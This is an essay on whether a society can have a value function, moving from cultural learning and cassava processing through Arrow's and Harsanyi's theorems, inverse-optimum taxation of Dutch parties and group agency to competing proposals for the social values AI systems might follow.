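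These experiments contain two searches, one inside the other. The outer search finds a reward that suits all the environments, such as a dislike of thirst. The inner search is the agent's learning, which produces a value function for the environment it lives in, reflecting details such as where the water is. Cultural success takes the place of F in the outer search, while people pursue food, praise and good marriages.

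Even there the fit is loose. The researchers wrote F down in advance and scored each reward function over many lives, but customs have no such single score, as footbinding showed. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, goes further and treats preferences as selective pressures, and selective pressures as preferences, in genes, brains and cultures alike. This gives all three a common vocabulary, but it blurs the difference between preference and selection. An animal that dislikes thirst looks for water, whereas under selection the animals that didn't look only leave fewer descendants.

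### Sanctions, and how people come to want things

Sanctions are literal rewards and punishments. When Nepalese villagers pen the cow of a farmer who took too much water, he loses milk and money, and he may take less next time. His neighbours impose this penalty, not society as a whole. They have their own reasons for doing so, and to the farmer they are part of the environment he is learning about.

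Sanctions may also change what people want. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose that culture shapes each person's reward function, or which outcomes they treat as good or bad in themselves. They call this desirability "value", but it is closer to reward than to a value function. A person's reward function need not change when they learn that sharing brings gifts, but it does change if they come to like having shared for its own sake.

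They describe two ways this happens. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something that people or animals naturally want. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, though no sugar water came with it.

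The other route is imitation. In one study, rewarding children aged three to five with plastic discs for correct answers did not improve their performance at a task. It did after they had watched other children receive discs, even though they couldn't see what those children were doing. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, considers this and similar studies the best evidence that people adopt one another's ends. But the children may have wanted the discs only as a means of being treated like their peers.

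People might also be conditioned second-hand, by seeing others rewarded or hearing stories about it. Rigoli and Lennon present this as an established finding. Rigoli is more cautious in a later paper, because nobody has yet tested whether observers still want the cue after the original reward has been spoiled, as the lithium chloride spoiled it for the rats.

Rigoli and Lennon illustrate the theory with French serfs in the Middle Ages. The lord ran the local court and punished disobedience, so serfs may have come to treat obedience as an end in itself. When the structure of society changes, people have new experiences of reward and punishment, and some of them acquire new ends. But imitation favors the old ends, because most people still hold them. This can lead to a period of conflict, such as the one between English textile employers who welcomed new machines and the larger number who kept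 to the values of the guilds.

People's ends can change because of outside events or their own actions. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population and strengthened the surviving peasants' bargaining position with their landlords. On this account, the peasants then began to want freedom, and revolted. By contrast, Max Weber argued that Protestants' own thrift helped to create capitalism, and others add that living under capitalism then led the Protestant middle class to want luxury. Rigoli and Lennon think the combination of conditioning and imitation is adaptive, because conditioning keeps people's ends tied to natural rewards such as food and safety, and imitation keeps them from abandoning old ends too quickly.

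The historical evidence supports this theory less well than the rat experiments do. Peasants may always have wanted freedom and revolted once they had a chance of getting it, in which case the plague changed their means and not their ends. The theory also has to explain attachment to abstract things such as respecting tradition, but the experiments used lights, tones and discs. Rigoli suggests that people generalise from many concrete cases and acknowledges that this is speculative. Finally, an end that helps a serf avoid punishment may mainly benefit the lord.

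### Are moral feelings estimates or ends?

If people acquire moral feelings through conditioning, those feelings may have begun as predictions. Guilt about hiding meat, for example, could come from the trouble that hiding meat once caused. In the usual account of reinforcement learning, which Singh and colleagues follow, a learned predictor of reward is part of the value function. On that view, the rats had an outdated prediction of food rather than a new goal.

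Rigoli agrees that the rats' attachment to the cue began as a stored forecast, but holds that it then became part of the reward function. A forecast should fade when the cue keeps appearing without food, whereas a change to the reward function should last. Conditioned reinforcers do usually fade, but animals' learned responses can return in a new setting, and most people keep the ethical values of their youth. Moral feelings may therefore arise as estimates do, but they resemble ends because later experience does little to correct them.

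They do come in degrees, which is one property a value function needs. People can feel worse about hiding a whole antelope than about hiding a bird. A traditional procedure usually lacks this property.

### Cassava and the missing prediction error

Processing cassava, also called manioc, is the best-known example of a tradition that seems to contain knowledge its users lack. Tukanoan women in Amazonia spend about a quarter of the day removing cyanide from the plant. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage. Henrich argues that people continue to carry out the later stages because they trust custom over their own judgement.

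Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the laborious early steps, up to boiling, remove most of the poison, and that anyone can tell when these steps have failed because the root tastes bitter and makes people sick. The final step is to let the mash sit for a few days, which takes time but little work. Dufour told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer.

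This reply weakens the case for blind faith, but the bread could still be safer for reasons its bakers do not know. A liking for sour bread would then work like the simulated animal's dislike of thirst, as a reward that is distinct from health but leads to it. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste because they already baked this way. They suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

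The tradition is an estimate only if someone can find it wrong. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, review a disease that permanently paralyses the legs and occurs when people in Africa eat badly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes a harm that is even harder to see, because it affects children who never develop konzo.

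| Sign of poor processing | When it appears | Who registers it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter taste | At the first bite | The cook, who can process the next batch for longer |
| Dizziness and vomiting | About four to six hours after a meal | The eater, who can reasonably blame the meal |
| Konzo | After several weeks of a high-cyanide diet | The family, who may blame sorcery; health workers have blamed a virus or polio |
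| Impaired thinking in children without konzo | Gradually | Researchers who test the children |

Even comparing villages may not reveal the slower harms, because a visitor could easily attribute a difference in health to the wrong cause. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that people living only five kilometres from badly affected communities almost entirely escaped konzo because they ate more fish or meat.

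The use of a newer technique, the wetting method, shows how people respond to errors they can see. Women mix cassava flour with water and spread it thinly for two hours in the sun or five in the shade, so that the cyanide escapes as gas. Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues taught the method in Mozambique, where drought had caused konzo outbreaks but recent cases were few (*Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 2015). In two villages 30–40% of households used it, and in the third, Cava, fewer did. In six villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where new cases occurred every year, 68–94% of households used it.

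Nhassico and colleagues conclude that the Mozambican women had little incentive, which is plausible but does not fit the village of Cava. Cava had the most konzo, and before the project 52% of its tested children had cyanide exposure high enough to put them at risk, compared with 10% and 6% in the other two villages. Fewer women in Cava received the training, which may have mattered more than incentive.

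Drought is a hard case for any learner that relies on recent experience. Cava's last outbreak was in 2005 and the training began in 2012. By then, a learner that corrected a tenth of its error each year would give the drought less than half its original weight, and after twenty good years about an eighth. Keeping separate estimates for wet and dry years would solve this if somebody remembered the dry ones. Once people fall ill in a drought, many villagers switch to fermenting the roots in heaps, which halves the cyanide. But drought makes the plant produce two to four times as much cyanide, so the flour still contains one to two times the normal amount.

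A cassava recipe is closer to a policy than to a value function, because it specifies soaking the roots for three or four days but not how much worse two days would be. A hungry family needs to know that when deciding whether to shorten the soaking. In some Congolese villages, people who cut it to one or two days developed konzo.

### Prices, elections and audits

Some modern institutions, such as stock markets, do produce numerical predictions about the future. Suppose a share pays its owner €5 a year, and buyers value each year's payment at 0.95 times the one before. Just before a payment, the share is worth 5/(1 − 0.95), or €100. If bad news then cuts next year's price to €90, the owner has 5 + 0.95 × 90 = €90.50, which is €9.50 less than expected. This is a prediction error in the full sense, because there is one stream of money, a discount factor, and an owner who bears the loss. But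 traders can also profit by guessing what other traders will pay, so a wrong price may last.

An election corrects a government at a definite time, but voters give a single verdict on several years of taxes, schools and foreign policy. The result does not show which decision was at fault, and it barely reflects the benefits of a dam that will take thirty years to deliver them. For politicians, losing office is a sanction rather than an estimate of value.

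Pension funds come closer to a value function than auditors do. An ordinary audit compares a firm's accounts with its records, so it finds errors about the past. A pension fund's actuaries forecast payments over decades, then check every few years how long members have lived and what the investments have earned. Their forecast covers only one fund's money, and combining it with other people's interests would require some way of weighing them.

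An accurate estimate of one stream of rewards can also mislead people about the others. If a cassava mill cut its soaking time from four days to two, it could sell more flour, and its share price might rise. The new price could be an exactly right forecast of payments to the owners. Some of the mill's customers would develop konzo, but this would lower the price only if customers stopped buying or a court made the owners pay.

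## Whether a society can have a value function

The cassava mill's share price could be an accurate forecast for its owners while some of its customers lost the use of their legs. A value function for the whole society would have to measure the owners' money and the customers' health on one scale. Economists do part of this with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a society by its members' preferences or well-being.

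People have tried to obtain a society's ranking of outcomes by combining what its members want, by inferring it from what the government does, and by treating the society as an agent with its own aims. Even a successful attempt gives only a ranking. A value function in reinforcement learning must also account for how likely each outcome is and how soon it will come.

### A majority that goes in circles

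Suppose a village council has three members and enough money for one project. Ann ranks repairing the ditch first, building a school second, and lowering the water fee third. Ben's order is school, fee, ditch. Carla's is fee, ditch, school.

By two votes to one, the council prefers the ditch to the school (Ann and Carla), the school to the lower fee (Ann and Ben), and the lower fee to the ditch (Ben and Carla). The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. No set of numbers can represent the majority's preferences, because the ditch would need a higher number than the school, the school than the fee, and the fee than the ditch.

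The cycle also lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the outcome. If the council first compares the ditch with the school and then compares the winner with the fee, it lowers the fee. If it starts with the school and the fee, it repairs the ditch. If it starts with the fee and the ditch, it builds the school.

Cycles need not be common. If three voters each picked one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or one in 18. On some questions, cycles can't occur. Suppose the council has to decide whether each field gets one, two or three hours of water, and each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of such people always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's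 *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that such preferences arise naturally when everyone cares about the same feature of the options, and cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. People who learned their norms from the same elders may well agree on which feature matters, even if they favour different options.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a ranking for their society. He wanted the rule to meet conditions that now usually appear in this form:

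- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the members turn out to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member prefers one option to another, so does the society.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the society ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences the society always shares.

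Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's order, always produces a ranking but breaks the independence condition. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. The first voter has a reason to lie and rank B last, because B then drops to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

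A society can also ask people to grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, rather than just order them, and then rank the options by their middle grade. This method meets the counterparts of all five conditions when the number of voters is odd. Arrow said in 2012 that his theorem had left grading out. But "good" has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a result closely related to Arrow's applies if people may have very different standards for awarding a grade.

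The theorem is about rules that must work for any preferences people might have, so it does not show that a particular society lacks a ranking. A like-minded village may have a clear one. But the ranking also depends on which options people compare. Many of the Somali women in the student survey that Mackie cites evidently preferred a society without genital cutting, but preferred to follow the custom as long as others did. A vote on whether to cut one's own daughter and a vote on whether everyone should stop could therefore give opposite results even if no one was confused. People might want something different again if they were better informed.

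### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's rule uses only the order in which people rank options. In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem that uses more information, because it also considers how people choose between gambles. It has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences between gambles follow the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. It is then possible to give every outcome a number, that person's utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
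2. The society's preferences between gambles follow the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the society, and if every member prefers one of them, so does the society.

From these premises it follows that the society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of member i and aᵢ is that member's weight.

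To see why, suppose one option gives Ann and Ben a utility of 0.5 each for certain, and the other is a coin toss that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Each averages 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise the society must be indifferent too. By the second premise, the society values the toss at the average of its utility if Ann wins and its utility if Ben wins, so its utility when both have 0.5 must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant, which doesn't affect which options the society prefers) satisfies all these requirements.

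Applied to the council, the theorem removes the cycle. The utilities below are invented but match each member's order.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Sum with equal weights | Sum if Ben counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the ditch | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Build a school | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| Lower the water fee | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The ditch wins with equal weights and the school wins if Ben counts double. The theorem does not determine which weights to use. It does not even define "equal weights", because doubling all of Ben's utilities would describe his choices just as well. Someone has to decide how a gain for Ben compares with a gain for Ann, a comparison Arrow thought made no sense.

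Suppose there is one dose of medicine and Ann and Ben are equally ill. If they have equal weights, giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, even though the coin would give Ben a chance. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may reasonably care about that chance, in which case its preferences should not follow the second premise.

Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose Ben is indifferent between 40 sacks of grain for certain and a coin toss for 100 sacks or none. Expected utility theory then puts the utility of 40 sacks halfway between the utilities of none and 100. Ben may be indifferent because the first 40 sacks do him as much good as the next 60, or just because he hates gambling. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only a formula in the form of a sum.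 John Weymark added that even this form is a matter of convenience, because other ways of assigning numbers to the same preferences would not give a sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by imagining an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's well-being. They assume that this ranking can extend to gambles without violating Harsanyi's premises. They then prove that the well-being numbers must match the utilities that people reveal when they gamble, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who accepts the premises must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. The proof answers Sen only if one grants the strong assumption about gambles. If Ben hates gambling, the observer's ranking cannot be extended to them. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that the weights may be unequal,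 and that their result answers Sen's objection to Harsanyi without giving anyone a reason to be a utilitarian.

### Buchanan's objection

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was wrong to expect a society's choices to be consistent in the way a person's should be. A person who prefers the ditch to the school, the school to the fee and the fee to the ditch is probably confused. But a council's decision is just the result of applying a voting rule to three people's choices. In a passage that DBx (2017) quotes in *Quotation of the Day*, Buchanan wrote that voting and markets both rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". He even saw an advantage in cycles, because people who lose one vote can hope to join a different majority later.

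He developed the point with Gordon Tullock in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argued that unless we think of a society as a kind of organism, we have no reason to expect its decisions to serve a particular goal or show any order. They added that even if changing the rules could produce order, it is not obvious that order would be desirable.

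Arrow first defended his demand for a social ranking as part of what it means to choose rationally. In the 1963 edition of his book, he gave a better reason, that a ranking makes the final choice independent of the path that led to it. Without one, the chair of the village council can determine which project wins by choosing the order of the votes. Charles Plott later showed that the choice can be independent of the path even if the society's ties are not fully consistent, for example if it is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C. However, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that allows such ties and meets Arrow's other conditions creates a group of oligarchs. The society adopts any preference they all share, and each of them can veto any preference opposed to their own.

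Arrow's second reason is a good reason to want a society to have a ranking, but it is not evidence that any society has one. Economists still use social welfare functions, and a contributor to Econlib, an economics website, lists climate economics, tax theory and growth theory as fields that depend on them. A respondent on the same site asks why that should matter, since neither markets nor democracies combine people's preferences into a coherent ranking and both may be justified without one.

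The two positions are compatible. Someone who compares two carbon taxes has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, and writing down the weights lets others dispute them. But those weights belong to the economist, or to whoever commissioned the study, and another economist could use different ones for the same country. Buchanan's objection is therefore strong against the claim that a society has a social welfare function, but it gives little reason to stop using one to give advice.

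### Working backwards from a tax rate

A government's decisions might reveal the weights it actually uses. An economist who knows how much a government cares about people at each level of income can calculate the tax schedule that suits it best. Inverse-optimum taxation reverses this calculation. The economist starts from the taxes people actually pay, assumes that they are the best ones by the government's own standards, and solves for the weights. For people with top incomes, the simplest version of the formula is

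g = 1 − a·e·t/(1 − t)

Here g is the value the government places on one more euro for a top earner, compared with a euro of public money. The variable t is the tax rate on an extra euro of top income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which top earners' income rises when the share they keep of each extra euro rises by 1%. The parameter a measures how unequal top incomes are. If a is 1.5, people above any high threshold earn three times that threshold on average.

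Suppose the threshold is €100,000, the average income of people above it is €300,000, and the government considers raising the top rate from 50% to 51%. These people would then keep 49 cents of each extra euro instead of 50, a 2% drop.

| For each top earner | If e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax if income stays the same (1% of €200,000) | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Fall in income | €1,500 | €3,000 |
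| Tax lost on that income, at 50% | €750 | €1,500 |
| Net gain in public money | €1,250 | €500 |
| Implied weight g | 0.625 | 0.25 |

In both cases the top earner is about €2,000 worse off. The lost income adds little to this, because the earner gains free time. If 50% is already the best rate, the government must regard the earner's loss and the public gain as equal. With the lower elasticity, it must therefore count the €2,000 loss as equivalent to €1,250 of public money, so g is 0.625. With the higher elasticity, it counts the same loss as equivalent to only €500, so g is 0.25.

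The same 50% tax rate can thus come from a government that gives top earners a fairly high weight and thinks they respond little to taxes, or from one that gives them a low weight and thinks they respond a lot. Nobody can tell from the tax law alone which kind of government set the rate.

### What four Dutch parties seemed to value

*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) reduces this ambiguity by using the same elasticities as the CPB, an official economic research agency in the Netherlands. Since 1986 the CPB has calculated the effects of parties' election programmes before each national election. The parties send it detailed proposals, and both politicians and journalists treat its figures as authoritative. Jacobs and colleagues, who studied the programmes for the 2002 election, could therefore at least assume that the parties had all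 seen the same estimates.

They calculated weights for four parties: the Socialists, Labour, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. All four gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, especially the two left-wing parties. Less expectedly, the weight rose between low-paid workers and people with middle incomes in every programme, so even the Socialists appeared to value a euro more if it went to someone in the middle. The weight on top earners was also slightly below zero under the existing taxes, which, taken literally, means giving up public money to make rich people poorer. The two left-wing programmes pushed that weight lower.

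The negative weights depend on the elasticities. Jacobs and colleagues use a formula like the one above, with a small correction for how people change the amount they work when they become richer or poorer. Dutch top incomes are less unequal than in the example, with an a of 3.158. With the agency's elasticities, this formula gives top earners a weight of zero when they lose about 57% of an extra euro in tax, or about 73% if the elasticities are half as large. Halving the elasticities removed the negative weights in the study, so a party that believed the rich respond less to taxes than the agency thought may not have wanted to harm them. The higher weight on middle incomes remained whether the researchers raised or lowered the elasticities by half.

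Some of the weights are unlikely to reflect anyone's values. The Socialists proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000. The calculated weights jump near that income, which would mean the party cared much more about families just below it than about families just above it. The jump is more likely a side effect of how the party designed the subsidy.

The four programmes also stayed close to the taxes already in force. Jacobs and colleagues found that three of the parties' programmes changed the spread of the weights across incomes by 2 to 5%, while the Socialists' programme changed it by 14%. They suggest that parties compete for the many middle-income voters, expect to need coalition partners, and face organised groups that would resist change. For this reason they call their results "political weights" and do not claim to have found a social welfare function.

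Many past governments shaped existing taxes, each changing some of what it inherited. The weights calculated from these taxes show what a single planner would have had to value to choose the whole schedule at once. The method assumes such a planner and does not test whether one exists, since it would also produce weights for a schedule that arose by accident.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

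Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a learner's reward from its behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that any observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions, including one that gives zero reward for everything and so makes every policy equally good.

The hunter who could share or hide his meat illustrates the difficulty. In the original example, sharing brought a reward of 2 a day, and hiding the catch brought 3 on the first day and 1 a day afterwards. Suppose we see a hunter hide his meat. He may be impatient, with a discount factor below 0.5. He may be as patient as before, with a discount factor of 0.9, but get less than 1.2 a day from sharing because he cares little for his neighbours' gifts. Or he may want exactly what other hunters want but wrongly believe that nobody will find out.

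Once mistakes are possible, many more explanations fit a person's behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour could come from a person who pursues a goal perfectly, a person who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to pursue it, or a person who has no goal and acts from fixed habit. These explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so observation cannot decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring simple explanations does not help, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one. An observer has to add assumptions about how the person tends to go wrong.

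We make such assumptions easily about other people because we know from experience how hunger, haste and forgetfulness affect behavior. We have much less basis for making them about governments. A negative weight on top earners could reflect hostility to the rich, a mistaken belief about how they respond to taxes, or a compromise that nobody in the government would defend. To know which of a government's acts are mistakes, an observer must know something about its aims from another source.

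Watching how a government responds to new information would still help. Suppose the Dutch agency doubled its estimate of how strongly top earners respond to taxes. If the parties then lowered their proposed top rates by roughly the amount the formula predicts, we could reasonably infer that they were balancing public money against the interests of the rich. If their proposals stayed the same, habit or bargaining would be the better explanation. This test assumes the parties are somewhat competent, but unlike the original calculation, it could give evidence that they were not making this trade-off.

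### When a group has a view of its own

Some groups state reasons for their actions, which gives an observer more evidence about their aims. Courts are the clearest example, and they also show how a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder has to pay for a leaking window. Under the law, he must pay if he had a duty to the owner and his work was careless.

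| | Did he have a duty? | Was the work careless? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the builder had a duty, that he was careless, and that he need not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the study of such cases to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's 1986 discussion of courts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that any rule, not just majority voting, will sometimes give an inconsistent or incomplete result if it treats all members alike and all questions alike, and accepts any consistent set of opinions.

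The judges can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on duty and carelessness and letting the verdict follow. The builder then has to pay, even though two of the three judges think he should not. List and Pettit argue that any group that wants to stay consistent across many linked decisions will sometimes have to accept a conclusion that most of its members reject. The group's view on a question is then not just a summary of its members' views on that question. This is part of their case for calling some organised groups agents.

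The idea that groups have minds has long had opponents. The psychologist Floyd Allport argued in *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science* that a group mind exists only in individuals and affects the world only through them, and that the idea fails to explain anything. List and Pettit can accept the claim about individuals, because a court needs only its judges and their procedure to reach a verdict that most of them oppose. The claim about explanation is more serious. Perry, in *Is There a Social Mind?* (1922), considered the question one of interpretation rather than fact, because the meaning of "social mind" was itself in doubt.

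The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that makes whether a society has goals partly a question of fact. An observer assumes that a thing has certain beliefs and goals, works out what it should do given them, and checks whether it does so. If this predicts its behaviour well, and better than any other practical method, then on Dennett's view the thing really does have those beliefs and goals. For a group, the rival methods should include simple ones, such as predicting that it will do whatever it did last year. By this test, the Dutch parties' values helped only modestly in predicting their 2002 programmes, since someone who knew the existing taxes could have guessed most of each programme without knowing which party wrote it.

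A single court passes Dennett's test within a narrow field. Lawyers predict its decisions from the rules and precedents it has accepted, and their predictions often remain good after a judge retires. The courts of a whole country may not pass. American state courts differed so much over the economic loss rule that assuming they all shared a single aim would have been a poor way to predict the decisions of any one state's courts.

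Firms probably pass this test most easily. One can predict that an airline will raise fares when fuel becomes more expensive and drop routes that lose money, without knowing who manages it. Its accounts give its managers a common measure of success, and its board can dismiss them if they fall short.

In some matters, it is useful to treat a state as a single agent with its own values. A new government usually repays its predecessor's loans, and lenders rely on this when they treat the state as one borrower that persists through elections. In other matters, one ministry may subsidise what another is trying to discourage, and it is more useful to know what each ministry wants than to ask what the state wants.

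A small community can also qualify if it has a way of making decisions together. Maine's harbour gangs are fairly predictable if we treat them as defenders of their territory. The Rendille may qualify too, if their elders did agree on the norm of cooperating with the Samburu.

A whole society has no procedure that turns the separate decisions of its state, firms, families and places of worship into one. China's Manchu rulers, for example, banned footbinding while families continued it. A single goal attributed to China, whether for or against footbinding, can explain only one of these behaviors. What the rulers wanted and what parents feared explain both, and adding a goal for China as a whole would not improve either prediction.

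### From a ranking to a forecast

Suppose a village has overcome all these difficulties and agreed on a score for how well each kind of year goes. A year in which it maintains its ditch scores 10. A year in which it neglects the ditch and spends the money on something else scores 12. A year with a collapsed ditch, which it can never rebuild, scores 4. The village can now rank the three kinds of year, but it still doesn't know whether to neglect the ditch.

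To find out, it needs a discount factor and a belief about how likely a neglected ditch is to collapse. With a discount factor of 0.9, maintaining the ditch for good is worth 100 and a collapsed ditch is worth 40. Neglecting the ditch is worth about 69 if it then has a 20% chance of collapsing each year, but about 108 if the chance is only 2%. Two villages that rank outcomes the same way can therefore disagree about whether neglect is better than maintenance, because they disagree about how likely ditches are to collapse. This calculation is possible with Harsanyi's weighted sum but not with a ranking of Arrow's kind, which orders outcomes without measuring how far apart they are and so provides no values to average.

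The discount factor raises a further problem if the villagers differ in patience. Suppose half have a discount factor of 0.9, half have a discount factor of 0.5, and the village gives everyone equal weight. A one-year delay then multiplies the value of a harvest by 0.7 on average. The village would choose 10 sacks of grain per villager now over 13 next year, because 13 sacks next year are worth only 9.1 now.

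The same village prefers to wait if the choice is between 10 sacks each in ten years and 13 in eleven. The impatient half value either harvest at almost nothing that far ahead, so the patient half decide. But when the tenth year arrives, the village will do the first calculation again and take the 10 sacks. It will abandon its plan even though each member could have kept to their own. No single discount factor produces both choices, so adding up the members' value functions does not give the village a value function like the hunter's. Applying the same discount factor to everyone would give it one, but that would overrule at least half of the village.

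## Whether AI should follow a society's values

A village whose members differ in patience may have no single value function, but an AI system that advises it about the ditch still has to recommend something. An obvious suggestion is that it should recommend whatever fits the village's own values. The case for this is the tracking argument, so called because the AI's conduct would track the society's values as they change. It has four premises:

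1. A society's values form a usable target, definite enough for an AI system to act on.
2. The process that produced those values gives them authority.
3. An AI system can identify them.
4. Following them works out better than following individual users, fixed principles or no values at all.

The argument that AI should follow a society's values is hard to fault for norms such as queueing or driving on the left, but much harder to accept for norms such as binding girls' feet.

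### Which values?

"A society's values" can mean what people do, what they say everyone ought to do, what they would prefer, or what they would prefer if they knew more. An AI system trained on what the Somali students in Mackie's example planned for their daughters would support genital cutting, and one trained on what they wanted for their society would oppose it.

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values, often leave open whether AI should follow a society's values. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most of the papers do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce a complicated moral outlook to a series of choices between two options. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value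 alignment* that social scientists know how to measure preferences and engineers know how to train on them, but that this does not make preferences the right target, since some people are sadists and prefer that others suffer.

People's preferences also do not always combine into a complete ranking of options, as Arrow's theorem showed. An AI system may not need a complete ranking. It can take into account that people in a village queue for water and condemn theft without having to determine whether the village would prefer a school or a ditch. A society's values can guide the system on settled norms but not where people disagree, which is where they are most likely to ask for advice.

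### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that an AI should aim for what he called coherent extrapolated volition. By this he meant what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, came closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. The AI would start from what people want now, work out how their wishes would change under those conditions, and act where the resulting wishes agree.

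The proposal handles footbinding well. If every family in a district knew what the campaigners against it knew, and could count on the others to stop too, nearly all of them would probably want to stop. The same families might still disagree about whether the eldest son should inherit the land, in which case the AI would get no instruction from the extrapolation.

The best-developed objection is in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. The paper retells a story from Yudkowsky's essay in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. The fundamentalists imagine that an atheist is building it instead, and ask what they could say to persuade the atheist not to impose atheism on everyone. Both sides come to accept the same arguments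 and hold back from imposing their beliefs. Leibo and colleagues doubt that real moral conflicts are like this. They think the proposal treats all such conflicts as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject.

A year later, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, named the assumption behind it the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom is that people with enough information, time and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which a geometer can replace without contradiction. They also doubt that it is true, because many disagreements persist when people get more education, information and time to think.

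Ideal reasoners might disagree. Suppose two families have harvested 100 sacks of grain, and the stronger family brought in 70 of them. One judge thinks people should keep what they work for and divides the grain 70 to 30. Another thinks people should get what they need and divides it equally. The judges may agree about who worked, who is hungry and what each division will lead to. If so, more facts would not help them agree, and faster thinking would help only if it revealed a mistake in one of their principles.

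The objection is still weaker than it seems, because evidence about actual people cannot settle what idealised people would conclude. Yudkowsky's AI also acts only where the extrapolated wishes converge, so if they hardly ever converge, his proposal gives little guidance but is not mistaken. But nobody can carry out the idealisation, so his defenders cannot show that the proposal would give much guidance. Even agreement would not be conclusive, since in Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners, perfect Bayesians who learned only from one another ended up with the expectations they had all started with.

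Leibo and colleagues do not assume that views will converge even on questions of fact, because standards of evidence also vary between cultures. This weakens their case. Later in the paper they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, which is more defensible because badly processed cassava, for example, paralyses people whatever their community counts as evidence.

### Many communities, many authorities

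Instead of one target for everyone, Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to behave appropriately in each setting. Appropriate conduct is what the people in a setting approve of, or at least do not punish. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers would be out of place in one that handles technical support, even if both run on the same model. Their framework has four principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** the system needs to know where it is, whom it is dealing with, and what the local customs are. This requires personal data, so they pair it with strong protection of privacy.
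- **Community customisation:** each community can shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators all have some authority, and their areas of authority overlap.

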